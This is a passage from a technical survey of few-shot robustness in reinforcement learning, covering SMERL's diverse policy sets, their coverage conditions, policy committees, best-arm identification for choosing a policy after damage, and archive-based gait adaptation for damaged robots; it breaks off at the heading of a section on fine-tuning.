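Policies that share a network need much less training than the same number trained separately. On one graphics card, Kumar and colleagues trained SMERL on the walker in six hours, the same time as plain SAC. The preliminary run roughly doubles the total time, but training five policies does not take five times as long. On the simulated ant and half-cheetah, the Line of Policies needed about as many interactions with the environment as a single policy. Training policies one after another loses this saving. Rietz and Stork (2023), in *Diversity for Contingency*, train them this way with a constraint that makes each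 new policy's solution unlikely under all the earlier ones, so they need neither a discriminator nor a weight to balance two rewards.

Training times leave out the work of choosing that weight. Kumar and colleagues picked $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ by training several versions of SMERL and testing each on a half-cheetah with an obstacle in its path. An engineer who doesn't know what will change has no such test to tune on. Gaya and colleagues make this their main practical argument for the Line of Policies. They used $\beta = 1$ for their main test results, and other values only to check how much the choice matters. DOMiNO's $\alpha$ is easier to set without such a test than SMERL's $\beta$, because the designer sets it by deciding how much return they are willing to give up.

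## For which changes will one of the stored policies do well?

Selection works only if at least one stored policy does well after the change. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, whether one did depended on the robot. For a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot, a push of 90 units at one joint cut the return of the policy that was best without a push from 663.9 to 191.0, but another of the hopper's five policies still returned 635.2. Under a push of the same size, the highest return from the walker's five policies was 122.2, compared with 894.2 without a push.

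### The environments that SMERL covers

Kumar and colleagues define a set of changed environments that SMERL should be able to handle. An environment $M'$ belongs to the set if its own optimal policy, $\pi^*_{M'}$, meets two conditions:

1. It loses at most $\varepsilon$ in the training environment: $R_M(\pi^*_M) - R_M(\pi^*_{M'}) \le \varepsilon$.
2. It produces the same distribution of trajectories in $M$ and in $M'$.

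The first condition uses the same limit on lost return as SMERL's training. The second means the change doesn't affect anything the new best policy does, so an agent can learn that policy without encountering the change.

A grid world with five rows and five columns illustrates the conditions. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row, the goal is at the right end, and each move gives a reward of −1. An episode ends at the goal or after 20 moves. The shortest route takes four moves and has a return of −4. Another 20 routes take six moves, stepping into a neighbouring row and back. With $\varepsilon = 2$, all 21 routes are good enough to store.

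Suppose an obstacle blocks the centre cell. The straight route runs into it and returns −20. The best remaining routes go around it in six moves and return −6. They would have returned −6 in training too, 2 below the optimum, and they never touch the obstacle. Both conditions hold, so the definition covers this change.

Next, suppose the floor is slippery and each move fails with probability 0.2, leaving the agent in place. Going straight is still best and takes about five moves on average. But the straight route always took four moves in training, and now it does so with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The second condition therefore fails, so the theory gives no guarantee, even though the set contains the best possible policy.

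*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example in which a slip ends the episode. The agent has to survive five steps along a corridor, so it succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$, or 0.33 when the slip probability $p$ is 0.2. Moving right is the best policy at any $p$, so storing more policies can't help there.

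The second condition is easier to understand if a slip moves the agent sideways. The straight route visits four of the 24 cells outside the goal. The policy's actions in the other 20 never affected its return in training, so the agent may walk in circles there. A neural network may generalise to those cells, and random actions during training will have taken the agent into some of them, but the theory does not account for either.

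In the third case, a wall fills the centre column except for its top and bottom cells. The best route now takes eight moves. It never touches the wall, so the second condition holds, but it would have returned −8 in training, 4 below the optimum, so the first condition fails. All 21 stored routes run into the wall and return −20, although the goal is still reachable.

For a walking robot, the second condition is easier to meet than it looks. A motor that has lost half its maximum torque doesn't affect a gait that never needs more than the remaining half. If such a gait is the best one for the damaged robot, and loses at most $\varepsilon$ in return on an undamaged one, the definition covers the fault. Kumar and colleagues state that small versions of their test changes meet both conditions. For the pushes, this can be only approximately true, because a force on a joint moves the body whichever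 policy is running.

### From unknown environments to known policies

Four propositions for discrete states and actions connect what SMERL can compute in $M$ to performance in the covered environments. They use a second set, $S_\varepsilon$, of all deterministic policies whose return in $M$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Proposition 1 states that the optimal policy of every covered environment is in $S_\varepsilon$. This follows directly from the first condition.

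Proposition 2 is the converse of this result. Every policy in $S_\varepsilon$ is optimal in some covered environment, so none is superfluous. The published proof changes the dynamics until the chosen policy is optimal, but doesn't show that the policy's trajectories stay the same, as the second condition requires. A simpler construction fills this gap by leaving the dynamics unchanged and subtracting a large penalty from the reward of every action that the chosen policy would not take. The policy is then optimal, and its trajectories stay the same.

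Proposition 3 replaces the search for high returns in unknown environments with a matching problem in $M$:

$$\max_{\bar\Pi}\; \min_{\hat\pi \in S_\varepsilon}\; \max_{\pi \in \bar\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \hat\pi}\left[\log p(\tau \mid \pi)\right].$$

The stored policies are chosen by matching each near-optimal policy $\hat\pi$ with the stored policy most likely to produce its trajectories, and making the worst match as good as possible. The second condition allows this because, if $\hat\pi$ is optimal in $M'$ and moves identically in both environments, a stored policy that makes the same choices as $\hat\pi$ will also make them in $M'$ and earn the best possible return there. The proof shows that a set with a match for every policy in $S_\varepsilon$ solves both problems, but not that the original problem needs so many policies.

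Proposition 4 connects the matching problem to SMERL's objective, the mutual information $I(\tau; z)$ under the constraint on return. It assumes deterministic dynamics and at least as many values of $z$ as there are policies in $S_\varepsilon$. The information splits into two parts,

$$I(\tau; z) = H(\tau) - H(\tau \mid z).$$

When each $z$ gives a deterministic policy in a deterministic world, $z$ fixes the trajectory and the second part is zero. Maximising the information then means making the trajectories as varied as possible. With 21 equally likely values of $z$ in the grid world, $H(\tau)$ reaches its maximum of $\log 21 \approx 3.04$ only if each value produces a different route. The constraint rules out longer routes and permits only 21, so the set must include all of them. After any covered change, the set therefore still contains an optimal policy.

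The argument also holds only if training finds the exact optimum, which no method guarantees for a neural network. Taken literally, the proposition also requires an enormous number of values, because it counts policies rather than routes. A policy that goes straight also specifies one of four moves in each of the 20 cells it never visits, so $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, different policies follow the same route. Counting routes is enough here, since unvisited cells can't matter while the second condition holds.

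### Too few policies, and a larger ε

SMERL trains five policies per robot, far fewer than Proposition 4 requires. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few, the theory needs a measure of distance between trajectories to decide which policies to keep. The measure is needed because five routes can have the maximum information for five values, $\log 5$, and still all be blocked by a single obstacle. In the grid world, this is true of any five of the 13 routes, out of 21, that pass through the centre cell. SMERL's practical reward is based on individual states, so it favours routes that share few cells and should make such a poor set less likely.

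A well-chosen set of policies can be much smaller than the theory requires. Suppose the agent stores only the straight route and the route that runs along the whole row above. If any one cell other than the start or the goal is blocked, one of these two routes is still optimal. Adding a third route, along the row below, is enough for any two blocked cells. The remaining 18 routes are needed only for more contrived changes, such as penalties on every move except those of one particular route. The number of policies a designer needs therefore depends heavily on which changes are likely, and Kumar and colleagues do not specify it.

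Raising $\varepsilon$ lets the set cover more drastic changes. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the agent may store eight-move routes, some of which get round the wall. But there are 110 eight-move routes, so the number of permitted routes rises from 1 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 21 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 131 at $\varepsilon = 4$. Trying each once would take 131 trial episodes.

If the number of policies stays fixed, a larger $\varepsilon$ may even reduce robustness. On the half-cheetah, SMERL was more robust when $\varepsilon$ was a tenth of the reference return than when it was larger, though Kumar and colleagues tested this with only one training run per setting. A likely reason is that a larger $\varepsilon$ allows worse policies without increasing their number.

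The same researchers also tested the first condition on the walker. As the push grew, the policy that was optimal under the push lost more return in the training environment, and SMERL's return under the push fell. This supports the theory only weakly, since a stronger push makes walking harder for any policy.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis measured coverage more directly by changing a simulated robot's mass and counting how many policies in each set still reached 90%, or 70%, of the best return from before the change. They expect many policies to fail and require only that some hold up much better than the rest. This check works for any set of policies, but only for changes that someone has thought of and can simulate.

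No practical set of policies can contain the exact optimum for every change. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider all possible transition probabilities for $n$ states and $m$ actions, with a reward that depends on the state. They prove that each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies is the unique optimum in an equal share of these environments. For any two policies, the proof swaps the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they disagree, which turns any environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is. With 25 cells and four moves there are about $10^{15}$ policies, so a set of five contains the optimum in only about five of every $10^{15}$ environments. This is less discouraging for robots, because in most of those environments a single move can land the agent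 in any cell, which a worn motor would not cause, and because the theorem doesn't count policies that are nearly optimal.

### Policy committees

Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, get a different guarantee by assuming more about training. Their method, PACMAN, has access to many training tasks, drawn from the same distribution as the tasks it will meet later. It aims for a committee of $K$ policies in which at least one is close to optimal on most new tasks, and works as follows:

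1. Draw $n$ training tasks and describe each by a list of numbers, such as a target speed.
2. Choose $K$ representative points so that as many tasks as possible lie within a distance $\rho$ of one of them on every number.
3. Train one policy for each representative and the tasks around it.

PACMAN is deliberately designed to cover most tasks rather than all of them. Ge and colleagues give the example of five target speeds, 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, where a policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of its target. With two policies, PACMAN's objective would put one at 11 and the other at 21, leaving only 100 uncovered. K-means, the standard clustering method, would put one at 100 and the other at 16, which fails on the other four targets. Leaving out the outlier is sensible for serving many users with different preferences, but less attractive for robustness, where the rare, extreme change may be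 the one that matters.

The coverage theorem takes $n \ge 9\log(5/\alpha)/(2\kappa^2)$ training tasks, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and $\kappa$ is a margin for sampling error. Let $c^*$ be the largest share of tasks that any $K$ representatives could cover at distance $\rho$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the committee then contains a policy whose return is within

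$$2Lh\rho + \eta$$

of the optimum for at least a share

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\left(c^* - K\kappa\right)$$

of new tasks. Here $h$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\eta$ is the shortfall that training leaves on any single task, and $L$ limits how fast the reward can change with the task description. This is the version without discounting.

The first expression follows from the similarity of rewards in nearby tasks. If two tasks are within $\rho$ of each other, their rewards differ by at most $L\rho$ at each step, so any policy's return differs by at most $Lh\rho$ between them. Using the first task's best policy on the second can therefore lose up to $2Lh\rho$, because that policy may earn up to $Lh\rho$ less on the second task than on the first, and the second task's best policy may earn up to $Lh\rho$ more.

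This step works only if all tasks have the same dynamics and differ only in reward. The theorem therefore does not cover weak motors, slippery floors or even the blocked path, which SMERL's definition does cover. Task descriptions must also be short, because the running time of the theorem's algorithm grows exponentially with their length. Ge and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably come close to the best coverage for long descriptions, even with a single representative.

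The factor $1 - 1/e$ caps the guaranteed share of new tasks at 63%, however many training tasks there are. For three policies, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 8,290 training tasks. It then guarantees a good policy for only 54% of new tasks, even if three representatives could cover every task. Ge and colleagues used 100 training tasks in their experiments with simulated walkers and runners. With so few tasks, $K\kappa$ is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at 95% confidence.

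The committees did much better than the theorem guarantees. On the half-cheetah with new target speeds, three policies trained with VariBAD, a meta-reinforcement-learning method that infers the task while acting, achieved a return of −54.0 after a short round of adaptation. A single VariBAD agent achieved −138.0. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons, Ge and colleagues trained on 30 tasks and tested on 20 others. They used a language model to turn written task descriptions into lists of 50 numbers. After 12,000 updates, the committee succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 44% for MOORE, the best single-policy method. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because the tasks differ in their dynamics and have long descriptions.

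A larger committee was not always better. In a separate comparison on Meta-World, success rose from 31% with one policy to 50% with two and 62% with three, then fell to 35% with four. Ge and colleagues attribute the drop to each policy having fewer tasks to learn from. SMERL's policies all practise in the same environment, so it doesn't divide training tasks among them.

### Arbitrary changes and noisy trials

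Neither theory covers an arbitrary change. SMERL's propositions apply only under the two conditions, and the committee theorem applies only to tasks from the training distribution. Schnitzer and colleagues also assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, but they drop most of the other assumptions. Their method runs any trained policy on a sample of tasks and calculates a lower bound on the probability that it will perform well enough on the next task. Both dynamics and rewards may vary between tasks. Their corridor example used 250 tasks with 1,000 episodes each, so the method is suited to testing before deployment rather than to a damaged robot that can run only a few trials.

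SMERL's propositions also assume that the agent can tell which stored policy is best, and give no bound on the error when it has only a finite number of noisy trials. Ge and colleagues do give one. If a committee contains a near-optimal policy for the new task, picking the highest average return loses at most a further $b$, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, after

$$p \ge \frac{32\,h\,(H+1)^2 \log(4/\alpha)}{(b - 2H)^2}$$

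episodes for each policy. $H$ limits how much the starting state can affect a policy's total reward in the long run, and $b$ has to be greater than $2H$. For episodes of 100 steps, $H = 1$, an accepted loss of 12 and 95% confidence, the bound asks for 561 episodes per policy, or 1,683 for a committee of three.

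## How should a small budget be divided among the candidates?

A damaged robot with ten or twenty trial episodes has far fewer than the 561 per policy that this bound requires, so it has to choose on weak evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how much returns vary between episodes and how the robot divides its trials among the stored policies.

Researchers study this choice as best-arm identification with a fixed budget. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each of the $m$ stored policies is an arm, and one episode with policy $\pi_i$ is a noisy draw whose mean is the policy's expected return in the changed environment, $R_i = R_{M'}(\pi_i)$. After $k$ episodes in total, the agent hands over one policy, $\hat\imath$. Its simple regret is

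$$r_k = \max_i R_i - \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\hat\imath}\right],$$

the expected return it loses by not always picking the best stored policy. Cumulative regret, another common measure for bandits, also counts the return lost during the trials. Few-shot robustness ignores that return, so simple regret is the right measure here. It is exactly the distance between the agent's score and the ceiling that the policy set imposes.

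### What a few episodes reveal

Take two policies whose mean returns differ by $\Delta$, and suppose the return of each episode varies around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, following a normal distribution. After $n$ episodes with each policy, the difference between the two averages has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The agent therefore picks the worse policy with probability

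$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. If the means are one standard deviation apart, one trial each gives the wrong answer about 24% of the time, and four trials each about 8%. Getting down to 1% takes 11 trials each. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed for the same error rate.

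Choosing the worse of two similar policies does little harm, though. The simple regret is the gap $\Delta$ times the probability of error. With one trial of each policy and a gap of one standard deviation, it is $0.24\sigma$, which is about the largest it can be. A smaller gap makes an error more likely but reduces the loss from it, and a larger gap makes an error less likely.

Real returns may not follow a normal distribution. A robot whose gait makes it fall in one episode out of five will stay upright in a single trial 80% of the time, and the return from that trial will not show the risk of a fall.

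### Dropping weak policies early

Uniform allocation runs every policy $k/m$ times and keeps the one with the highest average. With normal noise, its probability of error is at most

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \exp\left(-\frac{k\,\Delta_i^2}{4m\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $i^*$ is the best policy and $\Delta_i$ is how far policy $i$ falls short of it. The weakness of this rule is that a gait that falls over at once gets as many trials as the two front runners.

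Two well-known rules drop such policies along the way. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, describe both. Successive rejects, from 2010, removes one policy at a time:

1. Run every remaining policy until each has completed the same preset number of episodes.
2. Drop the policy with the lowest average over all its episodes so far.
3. Repeat until one policy is left.

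With $s$ policies remaining, the preset number is

$$\frac{k-m}{\overline{\log}(m)\, s}, \qquad \overline{\log}(m) = \frac{1}{2} + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \frac{1}{j},$$

rounded up. Sequential halving, from 2013, makes fewer and larger cuts:

1. Divide the budget equally over $\log_2 m$ rounds, rounded up.
2. In each round, share the episodes equally among the remaining policies.
3. Drop the worse half, and start the next round.

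The original version of sequential halving ranks policies using only the episodes from the current round, whereas successive rejects also uses those from earlier rounds. The following example shows how each rule divides 24 episodes among 8 policies.

| Rule | Policies dropped early | Episodes for each of the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | None | 3 |
| Successive rejects | One after 1 episode, four after 2, one after 3 | 4, with 4 episodes left over |
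| Sequential halving | Four after 1 episode, two after 3 | 7 |

If one rival is one standard deviation behind the best policy and the other six are far worse, uniform allocation picks the wrong policy 11% of the time. The original sequential halving does so 8% of the time, and a version that also counts the earlier rounds does so 3% of the time. If all seven rivals are one standard deviation behind, the error rates are 37% for uniform allocation and 34% for the original sequential halving. The relative advantage is smaller because the best policy has an 18% chance of being eliminated after its first episode. Early elimination is therefore most useful when the damage has ruined most of the stored policies.

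For successive rejects with normal noise, Khair and Komiyama prove the bound

$$P(\hat\imath \ne i^*) \le \frac{m(m-1)}{4} \exp\left(-\frac{k-m}{8\sigma^2\, \overline{\log}(m)\, H_1}\right), \qquad H_1 = \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

$H_1$ measures how hard the problem is. One rival that is a tenth of a standard deviation behind adds as much to it as a hundred rivals that are a full standard deviation behind. The error falls exponentially with the budget, but the constants in the bound on the error make it weak for small budgets. With eight policies and all gaps equal to $\sigma$, the bound is above 1 at 24 episodes and doesn't drop to 5% until 708.

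No rule can improve much on the form of this bound. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) proves that every rule has some problem of difficulty $H$ on which its probability of error is at least of the order of $\exp(-k/(\log(m)\,H))$. Many researchers had expected that some rule would achieve $\exp(-k/H)$ on every problem. The extra $\log m$ arises because the difficulty of the problem is not known in advance.

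Khair and Komiyama improved the error guarantee of successive rejects by changing only its preset numbers, using fewer draws before the early cuts and more for the last comparison. As the number of arms grows, the guaranteed rate at which errors shrink approaches four times the original. The new schedule made fewer errors on ten of twelve simulated problems. For example, the error rate on arms with means taken from film ratings fell from 24.9% to 18.3%. On another problem, the error rate rose from 5.0% to 15.9% after the new schedule made its first cut at 27 draws per arm instead of 53.

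Those problems had 31 to 80 arms and budgets of 1,000 to 25,000 draws. With 8 policies and 24 episodes, rounding determines most of the schedule. The new rule drops four policies after one episode each and two more after a second, then gives the remaining two six more episodes each. This schedule is almost the same as sequential halving.

All these rules require knowing $k$ in advance, but a robot's battery may run out sooner than planned. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes running sequential halving with a small budget, then repeating it with double the budget each time. If a known budget of $B$ would have been enough, this takes at most $2B$.

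### The winner's score is too high

The trials used to choose a policy tend to overestimate how good it is. If five policies are equally good and each runs once, the highest of the five returns exceeds the true mean by 1.16 standard deviations on average. Choosing any of these policies does no harm, but the robot's later returns will on average be lower than the winning one. Averaging four trials per policy halves the excess to 0.58 standard deviations. Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem by running the winner in fresh episodes and reporting only those returns.

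Dropping policies early also biases their average scores. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that, after sequential halving, the average score of a policy that was not chosen is too low in expectation. An unlucky first episode can end a policy's trials before later episodes correct the average. An engineer who uses these averages to estimate performance after the next fault will underrate the discarded policies.

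### More candidates or more trials of each

A larger policy set gives the agent more chances of finding a good policy. The expected maximum of $m$ standard normal draws, $e_m$, is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. But with a fixed budget, each added candidate leaves fewer trials for the others.

A simple model shows the trade. Suppose the policies' true mean returns in the changed environment are themselves normal, with standard deviation $\tau$, and each policy runs $n$ times. The observed averages then have variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$, and only the share $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n)$ of the winner's observed lead is real. Compared with picking a policy at random, the expected gain in true return is

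$$e_m\, \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}.$$

For a budget of 20 episodes, this gives the following gains, in units of $\sigma$.

| Spread of true returns, $\tau$ | 5 policies, 4 trials each | 10 policies, 2 trials each | 20 policies, 1 trial each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\sigma$ | 2.26 | 2.90 | 3.34 |
| $\sigma$ | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| $\sigma/2$ | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| $\sigma/4$ | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

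If the damage affects some policies far more than others, it is better to try as many as possible once each. The split hardly matters if the damage affects them all about equally, because there is little to gain from choosing among them. The model assumes that the twentieth policy is as promising as the first. This will often be false for a set like SMERL's, because including more distinct policies may mean accepting worse ones.

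A MAP-Elites archive with thousands of gaits is too large for a robot to try every gait even once, so the robot needs to learn about many gaits from a trial of one.

### Searching an archive of 13,000 gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues solved this in *Robots that can adapt like animals* with a method they call Intelligent Trial and Error. Their robot has six legs and 18 motors, and each of its gaits is defined by 36 numbers. Before any damage occurs, MAP-Elites fills an archive with about 13,000 gaits, sorted by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. This takes 40 million simulated runs and about two weeks on a 16-core computer. The archive also stores each gait's simulated speed, which serves as prior knowledge, a first guess at how well the gait will work on the damaged robot.

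A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions, corrects the guesses after every trial. Let $p(x)$ be the simulated speed of gait $x$, and let $y_{1:t}$ be the speeds measured in the first $t$ trials, with gaits $x_{1:t}$. The new prediction and its variance are

$$\hat y_t(x) = p(x) + c_t(x)^\top C_t^{-1}\left(y_{1:t} - p(x_{1:t})\right),$$

$$s_t^2(x) = c(x,x) - c_t(x)^\top C_t^{-1} c_t(x).$$

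The function $c$ gives the assumed correlation between two gaits, which is 1 if the gaits are identical and shrinks as their patterns of ground contact diverge. The vector $c_t(x)$ lists the correlations between $x$ and the tested gaits. The matrix $C_t$ contains the correlations among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise.

One bad trial can lower the ranking of a whole family of similar gaits. Suppose the archive predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. The prediction for a similar gait, with a correlation of 0.5, falls by half of that shortfall, from 0.29 to 0.19. An unrelated gait keeps its prediction of 0.26 and now ranks above both.

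The next trial uses the gait with the highest optimistic estimate,

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \left[\hat y_t(x) + \kappa\, s_t(x)\right].$$

A large $\kappa$ sends the robot to gaits it knows little about. Cully and colleagues set it to only 0.05, because the simulated search had already done most of the exploring. The robot stops when the best speed measured so far reaches 90% of the highest prediction left in the archive:

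$$\max(y_{1:t}) \ge 0.9\, \max_x \hat y_t(x).$$

If the best gait tried so far measured 0.24 and no gait in the archive is predicted to exceed 0.26, the search stops and keeps that gait. Because this rule relies on the best single measurement, one that is too high by chance can end the search too early. The search also ends after 20 trials, a limit it reached in only 2 of 240 experiments on the real robot.

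Those experiments covered the undamaged robot and five kinds of damage or repair. The table gives median speeds in metres per second, with a standard hand-designed gait for comparison.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
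| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the first four conditions, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline, since the search also found a faster gait on the undamaged robot (0.32 versus 0.24). But that one-third advantage is too small to explain why the search's gaits were three to seven times as fast as the hand-designed one after damage.

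To find out which part of the method matters, Cully and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time in simulation. They took off each of the six legs in turn and ran every variant 480 times. The table gives the median of the fastest speeds found.

| Where and how the robot searches | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, Gaussian process with simulated speeds | 0.26 | 0.31 |
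| Archive, random picks | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive, Gaussian process without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive, policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| All 36 gait settings, Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| All 36 gait settings, policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit comes from having an archive at all. Picking gaits from it at random and keeping the fastest reached four fifths of the full method's speed, because a long search had already selected every gait in it. The Gaussian process did no better than random picks unless it started from the simulated speeds, because seventeen trials are too few to map a six-dimensional space from scratch.

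The policy-gradient rows are a weak test of adaptation. This version of the method uses 15 trials to estimate one gradient, so it took only one step in 17 trials, and it started from a random point instead of a trained policy.

The designer must choose how far the correlation between gaits extends. With a short range, each trial gives almost no information about other gaits, and the search seldom finished within 20 trials. It finished sooner with a long range but could dismiss a good region after one bad trial. Going from the shortest to the longest range lowered the median speed from 0.25 to 0.22.

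The same method controlled a real arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. It succeeded in every run under 12 of 14 kinds of joint damage, with a median below 11 trials. It succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs under the other two, because the archive lacked the movements that would have worked.

### What later archive methods changed

Intelligent Trial and Error needs a reset after each trial, and a robot alone in the field has nobody to reset it. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019) describes an earlier method, Reset-free Trial and Error, that avoids resets. Its archive holds gaits that lead to different places, and a Gaussian process learns how the damage shifts each destination. If the gait for walking forwards now veers right, a planning algorithm uses it when the robot needs to turn right. A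 six-legged robot with one blocked leg recovered 77.5% of its ability with this method.

Both methods start from simulations of an intact robot, so their predictions may be badly wrong for a damaged one. Kaushik and colleagues therefore built several archives, each for a different condition, such as a missing leg or a slippery floor. After every movement, their algorithm weighs how well each archive has predicted the results so far and picks the next gait from the most suitable one. In simulation, a damaged robot reached its goal faster with several archives than with one. The designers have to guess which conditions are likely, but a rough match may be enough, since the Gaussian process corrects the remaining prediction errors.

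*Dynamics-Aware Quality-Diversity for Efficient Learning of Skill Repertoires* (Lim, Grillotti and colleagues, 2021) reduced the simulation needed to build an archive by first screening new gaits with a learned model of the robot's physics. This took 50,000 simulated runs, compared with a million for plain MAP-Elites-style search. With a leg removed from the real robot, most of these archives still worked, but some relied heavily on the lost leg and did badly. The quality of the skills can matter as well as their diversity. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a robot learned its archive in the real world, but after a whole leg failed, this archive did worse than a less diverse one from a rival method that admits only near-optimal skills.

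Short trials can also favour the wrong gait. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, ran gaits repeatedly on simulated damaged robots to learn how their performance changes beyond the first second. After new damage, the robot chooses among 24 gaits in at most ten trials of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds each. To be cautious, it ranks gaits by their predicted performance minus a multiple of the uncertainty, whereas Cully and colleagues add a multiple of the uncertainty. Over 108 simulated tasks, the final gait scored 0.106 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1 than the gait found by a search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error.

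Part of that advantage comes from better prior knowledge, because Kim's predictions came from robots with the same three types of damage on other legs. The rival search relied only on how each gait performed on an intact robot. Kim's method also beat no adaptation by 0.086, so the rival search, after ten trials guided by misleading predictions, did about 0.02 worse than keeping the old gait.

A robot can sometimes do without an archive if it starts from a gait that partly works. In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) simulated soft robots of many shapes, disabled a fifth of their actuators, and allowed nine trials for adjusting the timing of the rest. The first three trials tested small, medium and large random changes to the old gait, and Zhang used a Gaussian process to choose the other six. Each robot was scored on the worse of two damage patterns. By this measure, the method improved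 69 of 75 robots and clearly beat random search and two evolutionary methods. Cully and colleagues' archive-free search failed at a similar budget, but it started from random gaits.

Zhang's robot keeps its old gait unless a new one beats it in a trial, so it can never end up with a worse gait. This guarantee depends on the simulator giving the same result each time a gait is tried. On a real robot, results vary between trials, so a worse gait may beat the old one by luck.

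### A bandit whose arms can adapt

The candidates can also be meta-policies, which are policies trained to adapt to a new task within an episode or two. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) choose among these in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DiAMetR, trains the first meta-policy on the original tasks and each further one against a wider range of imagined tasks. A meta-policy trained on a wide range handles unusual tasks but explores more than it needs to on ordinary ones. The best range depends on how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks, which nobody knows beforehand.

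DiAMetR uses Thompson sampling to find the best candidate. It keeps a probability distribution over each candidate's mean return, draws one value from each distribution, and runs the candidate with the highest draw. It then updates that candidate's distribution with the result. Candidates with high estimated returns run more often, and those with uncertain estimates still run occasionally.

In simulated navigation and object-handling tasks, DiAMetR matched or beat three standard meta-reinforcement-learning methods, including VariBAD, and its advantage grew as the test tasks differed more from the training tasks. Ajay and colleagues fine-tuned the other three methods on the same test data. Choosing the width at test time also generally beat fixing it in advance, but a fixed medium width did just as well when a simulated ant received a reward at every step instead of only at its goal.

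The budget was 250 runs of one or two episodes each, spread over many tasks from the same changed distribution. This setup suits a fleet of robots sent to a new site better than one robot with a broken leg. Thompson sampling is also designed to keep cumulative regret low, so it avoids candidates that look poor even when trying them again would improve the final choice. Successive rejects or sequential halving is a better fit when the budget is a few dozen episodes and only the final policy is scored.

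## How do fine-tuning and learned adaptation use test episodes?

Selection uses only the return from each trial episode. An episode of 1,000 decisions also contains 1,000 actions and their results, and a robot that could learn from all of them might end up with a better policy than any it has stored. How much it can learn from five or ten episodes depends on what it changes and on what its designers prepared during training.

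### A gradient from five episodes

The simplest way to change a policy is to continue policy-gradient training in the changed environment:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (G_i - b) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the average return. Without it, the update would make all the actions in an episode with a return of 100 more likely, even if every other episode also had a return of 100.

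A lot of noise remains because the whole episode gets a single score. If the robot walks well for 900 steps and then trips, the low return makes the 900 good actions less likely along with the mistake. Lucky and unlucky starting positions add more noise.

Having more weights makes this worse. Suppose an idealised policy has $d$ weights that affect the actions independently, and the return improves along only one direction in weight space. Even with an exact baseline and no randomness except the policy's own, the part of the gradient estimate perpendicular to that direction is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times as long as the true gradient, where $n$ is the number of episodes. With 1,000 weights and five episodes, it is 14 times as long, so the step points about 86 degrees away from the best direction. A small enough step still helps on average, but most of the change is random. Reducing the angle to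 45 degrees would take about 1,000 episodes.

Most fine-tuning methods therefore add a critic, $Q(s,a)$, to estimate the return still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards the target

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action. Every step of an episode provides such a target, and the critic can reuse old steps many times. The policy then moves towards the actions with the highest estimates.

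This replaces noise with bias. A new critic starts with random weights, so its early estimates have little to do with the task. Most changes to a policy that already walks make it worse, and moving towards the highest estimates selects actions whose values the critic overestimates. The return falls until the robot has tried enough of these bad actions for the critic to correct its estimates.

### Why the return falls before it rises

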